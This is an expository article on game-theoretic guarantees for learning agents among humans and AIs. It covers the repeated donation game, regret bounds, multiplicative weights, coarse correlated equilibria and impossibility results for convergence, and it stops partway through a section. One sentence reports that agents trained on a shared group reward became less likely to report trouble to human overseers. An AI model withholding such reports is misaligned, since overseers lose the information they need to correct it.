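# Game-theoretic guarantees for learning agents in mixed populations of humans and AIs

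## The question, the games and the learners

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, the moves available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. For most of the field's history, the players represented people, firms, states or animals. They now also represent AI agents, which are programs that choose actions by themselves and often learn which actions to choose by trial and error.

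In *Mathematics of multi-agent learning systems at the interface of game theory*, Wang, Fu and Chen (2024) note that learning agents work among people in trading, transport, healthcare and customer service. They ask how to ensure that agents driven by "model-free" algorithms with billions of parameters keep to human values and social norms, and they argue that game theory could make the answer transparent and rigorous. Their article sets a research agenda and contains no proofs. It proposes combining the mathematics of evolutionary game theory, which describes how a behaviour spreads through a population when individuals copy whoever does well, with that of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program adjusts its own behaviour to collect more reward. They also warn that reinforcement learners may settle at a point that is not one of the equilibria game theorists usually study.

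A rigorous answer would be a guarantee, meaning a theorem that play ends in or stays near a specified kind of outcome for a specified class of games, learners and partners. The hard case is the mixed population, in which humans and AI agents interact both with each other and with their own kind.

Learners of this size already exist. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models with seven billion parameters to play simple two-player games for reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to a model with 120 billion parameters. Up to nine copies of that model work together like a small company.

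### The donation game

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly although all do better if all cooperate. The easiest one to calculate with is the donation game. Each of two players either cooperates, which costs the player c and gives the partner a larger amount b, or defects, which costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns the following in a single round:

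| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, because it avoids the cost. But two defectors earn 0 each, while two cooperators earn 2 each. The donation game is therefore one kind of prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting on a cooperator earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

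A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection goes from 2 to 3. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation goes from 0 to −1. It is the only equilibrium of the single round, and it gives the two players the lowest combined payoff in the table.

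### What repetition adds

Suppose that after each round the same two players play another with probability δ. At δ = 0.9 they play ten rounds on average. A strategy is now a rule for choosing a move based on earlier rounds. A memory-one strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A reactive strategy depends only on the partner's last move, with probability p of cooperating if the partner cooperated and q if the partner defected.

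Always-defect has p = q = 0. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move, so p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat also has p = 1 but forgives a defection with probability q > 0. This forgiveness helps when a player defects by accident, because two tit-for-tat players would then retaliate against each other in turn, while two generous ones eventually return to cooperation.

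Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9, a player who always cooperates can expect to earn 20 over the whole game. One who always defects earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, and one who alternates, starting with defection, earns about 11. So a purely selfish player cooperates. More generally, one extra act of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by c now and raises a reactive partner's chance of cooperating next time by p − q, the partner's degree of reciprocity. The act is worthwhile when δ(p − q)b is greater than c, which with these numbers means a degree of reciprocity above 0.37.

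The same inequality limits how forgiving a cooperator can be. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, compared a population of generous tit-for-tat players with a lone defector among them, and found that the cooperators earn more as long as q is below 1 − c/(δb), about 0.63 here. At q = 0.5 the defector averages 1.65 per round and the cooperators average 2. At q = 0.7 the defector averages 2.19, more than the cooperators. No value of q meets this condition unless δ exceeds c/b, which is one third here.

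Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, looked beyond a lone defector and asked which reactive strategies hold up against every alternative, including rules with long memories. They call a rule a "partner strategy" if it never defects first and forms a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. Checking this directly would mean comparing the rule with infinitely many rivals. But against someone who responds only to your last move, you gain nothing by tracking anything except your own last move, so their proof needs to test only four simple rules. For the donation game without a final round, the partner strategies that remember one round are exactly those with p = 1 and q at most 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here. With a memory of n rounds, a rule that counts the partner's defections must lower its probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for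 each one.

So cooperation can be an equilibrium. But both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ, and there are many others in between, as the folk theorem shows. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, restates Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 version of the theorem for reinforcement learners. If players see all past moves, share a source of random signals and care enough about the future, and a mild technical condition holds, then the repeated game has an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its opponents could hold it down to.

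In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player can hold their partner's payoff down to 0 by defecting. Patient players can therefore average 2 each in equilibrium, or 0.1 each, or 2.6 for one and 0.1 for the other. Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting that agents "reached an equilibrium" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma conveys almost nothing. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it, so any prediction has to come from how the players learn.

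### Learning from reward alone

A model-free learner uses the rewards it receives to adjust its behaviour, without a model of its environment or its partners. Its behaviour is a policy, a function that takes in what the learner has observed (such as the moves of the last round or the text of a conversation) and returns a probability for each action. The learner repeatedly observes, draws an action from its policy and collects a reward until the game ends. An algorithm then changes the policy's parameters, which are the numbers inside the function, so that actions with better-than-usual results become more probable.

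In the method that Piche and colleagues used, the change is proportional to

A · ∇ log π(action | observation),

where π is the policy, ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable, and A, the advantage, is the reward from that point on minus the average reward in comparable games. Suppose a learner plays four single-round donation games against a cooperator, cooperates in two and defects in two. It earns 2, 2, 3 and 3. Subtract from each reward the average of the other three, and each cooperative move has an advantage of −0.67 and each defection +0.67. The update shifts probability towards defection. Against a defector the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and the advantages come out the same.

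A gradient learner is the idealised version, without sampling noise. It repeatedly adjusts its strategy slightly in the direction that most raises its own payoff. In the single round, raising its probability of cooperating lowers its payoff whatever the partner does, so it ends up defecting unless it starts out certain to cooperate. In the repeated game, rewards from later rounds also count, so the same rule moves the learner towards cooperation when it faces a fixed partner whose degree of reciprocity is above 0.37.

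When two learners face each other, neither has a fixed partner, and Piche and colleagues found that language models then do badly. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would not recognise the game. Every model they trained, each learning only from its own reward, began with rewards above the level of mutual defection and drifted down towards it. This is an experimental finding about particular models, and the training changed only a small set of added weights, leaving the billions of original weights as they were. It does not prove anything about model-free learners in general, but it shows that a model which starts out cooperative may not stay cooperative under this kind of training.

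### People who copy success

Models of human populations usually assume another kind of learning. Now and then a person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies that person's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)),

where the difference is the role model's payoff minus the person's own. The number β is the intensity of selection: how strongly payoff differences decide whom people imitate. Take the defector from above who averages 1.65 among generous players averaging 2. At β = 0 the defector copies a cooperator half the time, at β = 1 with probability 0.59, and at β = 10 with probability 0.97.

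Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that this assumes people measure success in the same way and can see both what others do and how well it works for them. A model-free learner needs neither condition because it learns only from its own rewards, but for the same reason it cannot copy a finished strategy from a neighbour.

How much imitators know about payoffs affects how often they cooperate. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe simulated the donation game at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, the ratio used here. Their populations cooperated 52% of the time when players compared average payoffs over all their games, and 37% when players compared only the payoff from their last round. At a ratio of 10, the rates were 98% and 51%. The populations also never settled permanently. Tit-for-tat displaced defectors, generosity gradually increased, and defectors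 returned once generosity passed the limit. The folk theorem allows the whole range of outcomes, and the simulated populations moved through much of it.

Barfuss and colleagues explain that the replicator equation can describe both kinds of learning, since its variables can represent either the share of a population that plays each strategy or the probability that a single learner gives to each action. Researchers can therefore apply results from one field to the other, though only for idealised learners without the randomness of real training. A mixed population may also contain players who do not learn at all. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models people who imitate one another alongside committed agents, which are AI agents that follow a rule fixed by the designer and do not learn from experience.

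### What a guarantee has to specify

Piche and colleagues then trained agents that reciprocate, and tested them against selfish opponents and opponents that were still learning. They acknowledge that these are tests, not proofs, and that a worst-case guarantee is hard even to define when the players' interests are neither identical nor directly opposed. To make progress, we need to state exactly what a given proof covers. This takes six entries, which the two theorems above illustrate.

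| | Partner strategies | Folk theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Which games | Donation game, repeated without end | Nearly all finite games, repeated by patient players |
| Which learners | None: the strategy is fixed | None: the strategies are fixed |
| Which partners | Any, with any memory | Players who follow the same equilibrium |
| What information | The partner's recent moves | All past moves and a shared random signal |
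| What conclusion | Nobody earns more against the strategy than by cooperating fully | Every payoff combination in a wide range belongs to some equilibrium |
| How fast | No claim | No claim |

Neither theorem includes a learner, so neither is yet a guarantee in the full sense. The other entries are just as easy to overlook.

Small changes in the game can matter a good deal. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two tit-for-tat players have no reason to deviate once δ reaches one third. In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is two thirds. Below that, a player does better by alternating between defection and cooperation. Giving all agents the same reward is a larger change. Zarov and colleagues train every copy of their model on the result of the whole group. This design removes the dilemma among the copies, so success there is little evidence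 about agents with separate owners.

Whether the mathematics of a single learner applies depends on the partner. If the partner follows a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, the learner faces an ordinary problem with a best answer. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this simplification fails once the partner is learning too, because the problem then changes while the agent is solving it. Cooperation that works among agents trained the same way can also fail with unfamiliar partners. When Piche and colleagues trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards in a game of dividing coins, the agents averaged 49.9 per round with each other, close to the maximum of 50. When paired with selfishly trained agents, they earned 17.5 and their partners earned 50.6.

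During training, the reciprocating agents of Piche and colleagues had access to signals computed from the other player's rewards. A laboratory that trains both sides can supply those signals, but a stranger's agent has no obvious reason to share them.

The conclusion may describe where play settles, or it may only bound a player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by always using the best single action against its partners' actual moves. A claim about where play settles must also say from which starting points. Barfuss and colleagues computed the paths of two idealised learners who share an environment that can collapse. From every start, the learners ended in full defection when they gave future rewards a weight below 0.7, and in full cooperation when the weight was above 0.85. Between those values, the outcome depended on their starting strategies. Speed also matters,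 because stopping the computation too early can give the wrong result. Some paths near the dividing line between outcomes looked settled after about 180 steps, stayed put for over 200 more, and then moved to quite different strategies.

### What counts as a good outcome

The conclusion of a guarantee must also name the kind of outcome that is supposed to be good, and the usual criteria can pull apart. Total welfare is the sum of the payoffs of everyone affected. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. An egalitarian criterion looks at the lowest payoff and tries to raise it. Consider a dilemma in which a lone defector gains an unusually large amount:

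| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Lowest payoff | Pareto efficient | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Only the first defects | 6 and 0 | 6 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Only the second defects | 0 and 6 | 6 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | No | Yes |

In this game, total welfare is highest when one player exploits the other, while the egalitarian criterion selects mutual cooperation. Pareto efficiency rules out only mutual defection, which is the one equilibrium of a single round. If equality just means equal payoffs, mutual defection satisfies it as well as mutual cooperation does. Many definitions of the prisoner's dilemma, including the one that Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe use, exclude games like this by requiring that two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a cooperator together, but real interactions need not meet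 that condition. When they do, total welfare and the egalitarian criterion both select mutual cooperation, and "cooperative" and "socially desirable" can seem to mean the same thing.

In the coin game of Piche and colleagues, the answer also depends on the period over which payoffs are counted. In each round, ten coins are worth 10 apiece to one player and 1 apiece to the other. If both players demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 and 5. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, the payoffs are 100 and 0, which is the highest possible total but very unequal. Each player is the one who values the coins more equally often on average, so over many rounds this policy gives both about 50 per round, against 27.5 if both keep demanding everything. A criterion applied round by round would rule out the policy, even though it leaves both players much better off over many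 rounds.

The sum also depends on whose payoffs it includes. Zarov and colleagues found that as their agents trained on the group's reward, they became less likely to report trouble to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, although they still almost always refused to take part in the harm. Alignment is the agreement between what an AI agent does and what the humans concerned want or value, and those humans may include people who are not players in the game.

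## What low-regret learning guarantees, and why convergence cannot be promised in general

It is much easier to bound a learner's regret than to prove where play will settle, and the bound needs almost no assumptions about the partner. Suppose a player has n actions, plays T rounds, and earns u(a, m) when it chooses a and its partners choose m. If it chose a₁, …, a_T while its partners chose m₁, …, m_T, its regret is

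R = max over a of Σ u(a, m_t) − Σ u(a_t, m_t).

The first sum is what the best single action would have earned against the partners' actual moves, and the second is what the player earned. A learning algorithm has low regret (called "no regret" in most of the literature) if R/T, the regret per round, falls to zero or below as T grows. A low-regret player can still earn very little if no single action would have done better.

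### Multiplicative weights

The best-known low-regret algorithm keeps a weight for each action. It works with losses between 0 and 1, where 0 corresponds to the best payoff in the game and 1 to the worst.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out the loss that every action would have had against the partners' moves, including the actions not chosen.
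4. Multiply each action's weight by e^(−η × loss), then play the next round.

At a learning rate of η = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 keeps about 90% of its weight, and an action with a loss of 0 keeps all of it. Over many rounds, the weight concentrates on the actions that have had low losses.

*Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) gives the standard bound of ln n/η + ηT on the algorithm's expected regret over T rounds with n actions. It sets η to √(ln n/T), which makes the bound 2√(T ln n). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 167 in total, or 0.017 per round. With a million rounds, it is 0.0017 per round.

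The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at n. Because the learner chooses actions in proportion to their weights, W falls a lot in rounds where the learner's expected loss is large. At the end, W is at most n · e^(−ηL + η²T), where L is the learner's total expected loss. W is also at least the weight of the best action, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that action's total loss. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L − L* ≤ ln n/η + ηT. A sharper analysis improves only the constant. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, show that the algorithm's worst-case regret is √(T ln n/2), about 59 in the example with 10,000 rounds.

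This proof assumes nothing about how the partners choose their actions. In his lecture notes *MW Updates and Implications* (2024), Xu describes the setting as a contest with an adversary, who picks the losses after the learner has fixed its probabilities but before the learner draws an action. The partner can therefore be a person, another copy of the learner, or a program built to harm it. This is a major advantage in a mixed population, because the designer of an agent does not have to know who the agent will meet.

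The information entry is more demanding because step 3 requires the losses of actions the player did not take. In the donation game, a player can calculate them from b, c and the partner's move, but a model-free learner observes only the reward for what it did. Low-regret methods exist for that case too. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, points to learning rules that use only a player's own past moves and payoffs.

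### Low regret in the donation game

Since defection always earns c more than cooperation in the donation game, it is always the best single action in hindsight, and

R = c × (number of rounds in which the player cooperated).

This equation holds for every sequence of moves and every partner. If regret per round goes to zero, so does the player's rate of cooperation.

With b = 3 and c = 1, payoffs run from −1 to 3, so defection's advantage of 1 becomes 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. In each round, the weight on cooperation relative to defection is multiplied by e^(−η/4). Over 10,000 rounds, with the learning rate from above (about 0.0083), the player's probability of cooperating falls from 50% in the first round to 11% after 1,000 rounds and 1.5% after 2,000. The player makes about 333 cooperative moves in total, whatever the partner does.

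Against a partner who reciprocates, this is a bad way to play even for a selfish agent. The regret formula compares the player's earnings with those of a defector whose partner goes on making the same moves, and a tit-for-tat partner would not have gone on cooperating. Policy regret corrects the comparison. It replaces each actual move m_t by m_t(a), the move that the partner would have made if the player had chosen a in every round so far:

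policy regret = max over a of Σ u(a, m_t(a)) − Σ u(a_t, m_t).

Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank the same behaviour in opposite ways:

| Player's behaviour | Earned | Best action against the actual moves | Regret | Best action counting reactions | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 200 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 3 | 3 | 0 | 200 | 197 |

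A learner can keep its policy regret low against partners with short memories by holding each action for a block of rounds, long enough for the partner's reaction to settle, and then comparing the actions' average payoffs. Against a partner with a reactive strategy, cooperation earns the higher average when the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, the same threshold as in the repeated game when δ is close to 1.

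The guarantee no longer covers every partner. One partner might cooperate forever if your first move is cooperation and defect forever otherwise, while another does the reverse. You have to make your first move before you know which of them you have met, so against at least one of them your policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. People who hold grudges pose a milder version of this problem. When the partner is also learning, m_t(a) depends on the partner's learning rule, which a stranger cannot observe.

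Policy regret still counts only the learner's own payoff, so keeping it low requires defecting against people who cooperate unconditionally. Low regret by either measure also doesn't protect a learner from a partner who plans several steps ahead and steers it.

### When every player has low regret

If all the players have low regret, it becomes possible to say something about the group. The relevant concept is the coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a device that draws a complete outcome at random, with one action for each player, and asks everyone to carry out their part. The device's probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would expect to gain by ignoring the device and committing to a single action before the draw. In symbols, for every player i and every action b,

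E[u_i(s)] ≥ E[u_i(b, s_−i)],

where s is the outcome drawn and s_−i is the others' part of it. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' draws are independent of each other.

Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow doorway every day. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes earns 1 and the other earns 0. If both go, they collide and earn −10 each, and if both wait, they earn 0. A device that picks one of them with equal probability to go first gives each robot 0.5 on average. If one robot ignored the device while the other followed it, always going would earn it half of 1 plus half of −10, or −4.5, and always waiting would earn it 0. Neither robot can gain by committing to one action, so the device's probabilities are a coarse correlated equilibrium.

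The robots do not need an actual device, because their shared history can serve as one. We can treat the record of everything that low-regret players have done as a probability distribution over outcomes. A player's gain from committing to action b against that distribution is exactly its regret per round for not having played b. If everyone's regret per round is below some small ε, nobody can gain more than ε by committing to an action. The frequencies of joint play therefore approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) extends this result to several stronger kinds of regret. Monnot and Piliouras establish an equivalence between low-regret play and coarse correlated equilibria, so a narrower prediction is unlikely without further facts about the game or the learners.

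The players can use different algorithms, and each has to know only its own payoffs. But the result concerns averages over all past play. Two robots that keep taking turns match the device's probabilities on average but never settle on fixed actions. Worse behaviour is common, and *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites a series of papers in which low-regret learners cycle, diverge or move chaotically while their averages behave well. An operator can learn little from such averages about what the agents will do tomorrow.

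The donation game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, constant mutual defection. A player who committed to defection would gain c times the frequency with which it had cooperated, so in equilibrium that frequency must be zero. Two low-regret learners therefore each average a payoff of 0 in the long run.

### A bound on welfare

In other games, low regret does put a floor under the group's welfare. Roughgarden's work concerns the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. He calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

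Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

Here C_i is player i's cost and C is the total cost. The players currently play s, and s* can be thought of as the best possible plan. The left side adds up the cost each player would incur by switching to its action in s* while the others keep their actions in s. In a smooth game with small λ and μ, a player who follows the plan alone does not incur too high a cost.

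If s is a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the left side of the smoothness inequality. Hence C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and when μ is below 1, the total cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the best possible. A similar argument works for low-regret players, even if they are not at an equilibrium. Over T rounds, each player's total cost is at most what its action in s* would have cost against the others' actual moves, plus its regret. Summing over the players, applying the smoothness inequality in each round and dividing by T gives an average cost of at most λ/(1 − μ) times the best possible, plus a term that vanishes as the regret per round does.

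The bound is informative for traffic. In a congestion game, each player picks a route, and the delay on each road depends on how many players use it. If delays rise in a straight line with the number of players, Roughgarden shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which gives a ratio of 5/2. This holds because a driver who changes route adds at most one car to any road. If y drivers would use a road under the best plan and z use it now, each of those y drivers, switching alone, would meet at most z + 1 cars there. The total over the y drivers is at most y(z + 1), which is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)z² for whole numbers.

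So if the best plan for a town takes 100 hours of driving a day, low-regret drivers will average at most 250 hours a day in the long run, whether they are people or routing programs. Whether people have low regret is an empirical question, which comes up again in the discussion of agents that learn to cooperate with an existing population. Real cases can be much better than the bound. Suppose two drivers choose between road A, where each driver's delay equals the number of cars, and road B, where the delay is always 2. If both take A, their delays total 4 and neither gains by switching. If they take different roads, the total is 3, so the ratio is 4/3, compared with 2.5 for the bound.

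Roughgarden also gives a version for payoffs, in which the inequality becomes

Σ u_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≥ λ · W(s*) − μ · W(s),

with W for total welfare, and low-regret players secure at least λ/(1 + μ) of the maximum. His examples include competition between firms over where to build facilities, where the bound is one half.

In the donation game, let s* be mutual cooperation and s be mutual defection. A player who switches alone to cooperation loses c and receives nothing, so the left side, summed over both players, is −2c. Maximum welfare is 2(b − c) and current welfare is 0. The inequality therefore requires λ to be at most −c/(b − c), which is −1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1. The guaranteed share of maximum welfare is then negative, which is lower than the zero share that mutual defection achieves.

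The problem comes from the structure of a social dilemma, not from negative payoffs. Adding 1 to every payoff removes the negative values without changing anyone's incentives. Mutual cooperation then totals 6 and mutual defection 2, and the inequality requires μ to be at least 3λ. The bound can therefore approach one third but never exceed it, and mutual defection already delivers one third of the cooperative total. In a social dilemma, the benefit of a lone act of cooperation goes entirely to someone else, whereas a driver who follows the best plan alone still gets a tolerable trip.

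### Learning rules that ignore other players' payoffs

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium is a stronger guarantee than low regret because it would let an observer predict what the agents will do. No simple learning rule has achieved it in general, and *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) explains why. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Strangers, whether people or machines, normally have to learn this way. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule in a broad class converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one.

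Their proof uses a game in which three players sit in a ring and each chooses between two actions. A player earns 1 for choosing a different action from the next player, and the third player's action doesn't affect that payoff. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time.

Suppose player 3, who responds to player 1, gets about 1.083 instead of 1 for one kind of mismatch. The equilibrium moves to a point where player 1 uses its first action 52% of the time and the others stay at 50%. A rule that converges in this altered game must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at rest at that point in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%. The same argument applies to the other two players, so none of them directly corrects its own deviation.

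This rules out the kind of stability Hart and Mas-Colell require. Near an equilibrium, a matrix describes how each player's deviation affects each player's movement. The direct corrections are the diagonal entries, which are now all zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability would require every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, and their sum would then be negative. From some starting points close to the equilibrium, play moves away from it.

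The proof assumes that players adjust smoothly, without randomness, on the basis of current strategies alone, but it does not assume that they try to raise their payoffs. If uncoupled players can instead experiment at random and remember the last two rounds, Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that they can reach an equilibrium without randomised strategies whenever one exists. They find it by a kind of search, which may take very long. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, a narrower class than coarse correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, only half seriously, a conservation law under which either the equilibrium or the learning must involve some coordination.

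The theorem does not apply to Piche and colleagues' reciprocating agents during training, because the signals about their partner's rewards make their learning coupled. But any further learning among strangers would normally be uncoupled.

### Learning rules that may use everything

Would full knowledge of everyone's payoffs help? Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the condition that learning is uncoupled and still find a game that defeats every deterministic rule, in a certain sense of convergence. It is a variant of rock-paper-scissors with these payoffs for the row player and the column player:

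| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The Nash equilibria of this game form a closed loop with six sides. Milionis and colleagues require a convergent rule to leave players where they are at any equilibrium. There must also be a quantity that falls whenever play is away from equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria. In this game, such a rule would have to draw the whole solid space of strategies into a thin tube around the loop, with a hole through the middle. No continuous motion that holds the loop in place can do this, just as a rubber disc cannot shrink onto its own rim without tearing.

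Both the game and the definition of convergence are special. The game is degenerate, meaning its loop depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost every small change to the payoffs breaks the loop into separate points. Milionis and colleagues prove that a convergent rule exists for every nondegenerate game. The rule is to pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it.

The 2022 version of the paper partly answers the objection about ties by considering approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than ε by switching strategies. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1 and ε up to about 0.09, the impossibility extends to a neighbourhood of games, but only under the stronger requirement that play stops at every approximate equilibrium. These impossibility results do not apply to randomized rules. For example, a rule that jumps to random strategies until it lands close to an equilibrium eventually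 works, but takes exponentially long.

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) consider convergence in its ordinary sense, that play from every starting point ends at some equilibrium. Heading straight for a chosen equilibrium then works in every game, including the degenerate one. But this hardly counts as learning, because a player has to know the equilibrium before taking the first step. They therefore require that the time needed to compute each step grow only polynomially with the size of the game.

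They prove statements of the form "if such a rule existed, two classes of problems would be the same". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and most computer scientists believe that some of these have no quick solution. CLS is a class inside PPAD, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller. NP = RP would mean that algorithms using random guesses can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

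| Kind of rule | What quick steps in every game would imply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for one equilibrium | P = PPAD | Proved |
| Divides the strategies into regions, each with its own equilibrium | NP = RP | Proved |
| Any convergent rule with a measure of progress that is also quick to compute | PPAD = CLS | Proved |
| Any convergent rule | P = PPAD | Conjecture |

The proof of the first row is short. A single step of the rule gives a direction, and the equilibrium lies on the line in that direction. Biggar and colleagues provide a fast method for finding any equilibrium on a given line, so one step that can be computed quickly would be enough to solve the game.

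The last row is harder because a rule with quick steps could need exponentially many of them, and so still take too long to reach a solution. Biggar and colleagues also show that the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at selected points, probably cannot settle the matter. Unless P equals PPAD, someone could answer every query consistently without revealing where any equilibrium is. A practical, deterministic rule that converges in every game may therefore exist, although nobody has found one in more than seventy years. Biggar and colleagues would rather stop treating the Nash equilibrium as the prediction and instead describe the cycles and resting points that a standard learning process approaches.

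### Games where learning does converge

All these results concern rules that must work in every game, and large families of games are much easier. The most useful family is potential games, which include congestion games. In a potential game, a single function of the outcome, called the potential, rises whenever a player gains by changing only its own action and falls whenever the player loses by doing so. If players improve one at a time, each change raises the potential, and because a finite game has finitely many outcomes, the changes must stop. They stop where no player can improve, which is a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell list other families in which uncoupled rules converge, including two-player games with directly opposed interests and games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions.

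Few games are potential games, but learning may still converge in many others. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies games with randomly drawn preferences and no ties. When there are many players relative to the number of actions, about 63% of such games have an equilibrium without randomised strategies. In all but an exponentially small fraction of those, a simple uncoupled rule finds one. In each round, each player repeats its last move with some fixed probability and otherwise plays its best response to the last round. Johnston and colleagues make no claim about how long this takes. Social dilemmas also differ from randomly drawn games, because their structure sets private gain against the common good.

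The donation game is one of the easy cases. Defection dominates cooperation, and the game has a potential equal to −c times the number of cooperators. Each time a selfish learner switches to defection, this potential rises and total welfare falls by b − c. Learning therefore converges reliably, but to the outcome with the lowest total welfare. The loop of equilibria in the game of Milionis and colleagues is also a poor guide to welfare, since it contains one outcome that pays both players 1, another that pays both 0, and a third that pays −1 to one player and 0 to the other.

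## Populations of selfish learners who change partners

In the repeated donation game, whether selfish learning ends in defection depends on the strategies of the other players, who are usually learning too. Three studies follow large populations of selfish learners, and each finds conditions under which the learners come to cooperate. Most of that evidence comes from simulations, and the proofs cover less than the simulations do. Each learner adjusts only one to five numbers, so the studies don't show how learners with billions of parameters would behave.

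### When cooperation pays a selfish learner

The threshold on a partner's degree of reciprocity, introduced earlier for a single act of cooperation, also decides which way a gradient learner moves. Suppose two players with reactive strategies play without a final round and cooperate in shares x₁ and x₂ of the rounds. With r₂ = p₂ − q₂ as player 2's degree of reciprocity,

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Player 1's average payoff per round is therefore

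bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Player 1 can change only x₁, which it increases by raising p₁ or q₁. Its payoff rises with x₁ if its partner's degree of reciprocity, r₂, is greater than c/b, and falls if r₂ is smaller. So a gradient learner becomes more cooperative exactly when r₂ exceeds c/b.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, build their analysis on this condition. They mostly use b = 1 and c = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.5. With those values, two partners who are equally forgiving give a learner opposite incentives:

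| Partner | Degree of reciprocity | Learner always defects | Learner cooperates half the time | Learner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, q = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| p = 0.4, q = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Each extra unit of cooperation gains the learner 0.3 with the first partner and loses it 0.2 with the second. The learner's own strategy doesn't affect whether it learns to cooperate more or less. Someone who always cooperates has a degree of reciprocity of zero, so a gradient learner that meets only such people learns to defect on them.

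The learner's two probabilities do not change equally fast. Rearranging Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient gives

- for p₁: (br₂ − c) · x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)
- for q₁: (br₂ − c) · (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂).

The parameter p₁ matters only after the partner has cooperated, and q₁ only after the partner has defected. A learner surrounded by defectors therefore quickly loses its forgiveness, q, but keeps its p almost unchanged, so it is still ready to return cooperation if anyone offers it.

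### Fixed pairs and random partners

Two learners who only face each other rarely end up cooperating. If p and q start at random, each player has a one in eight chance of starting with a degree of reciprocity above 0.5, and both players exceed 0.5 in only one pair out of 64.

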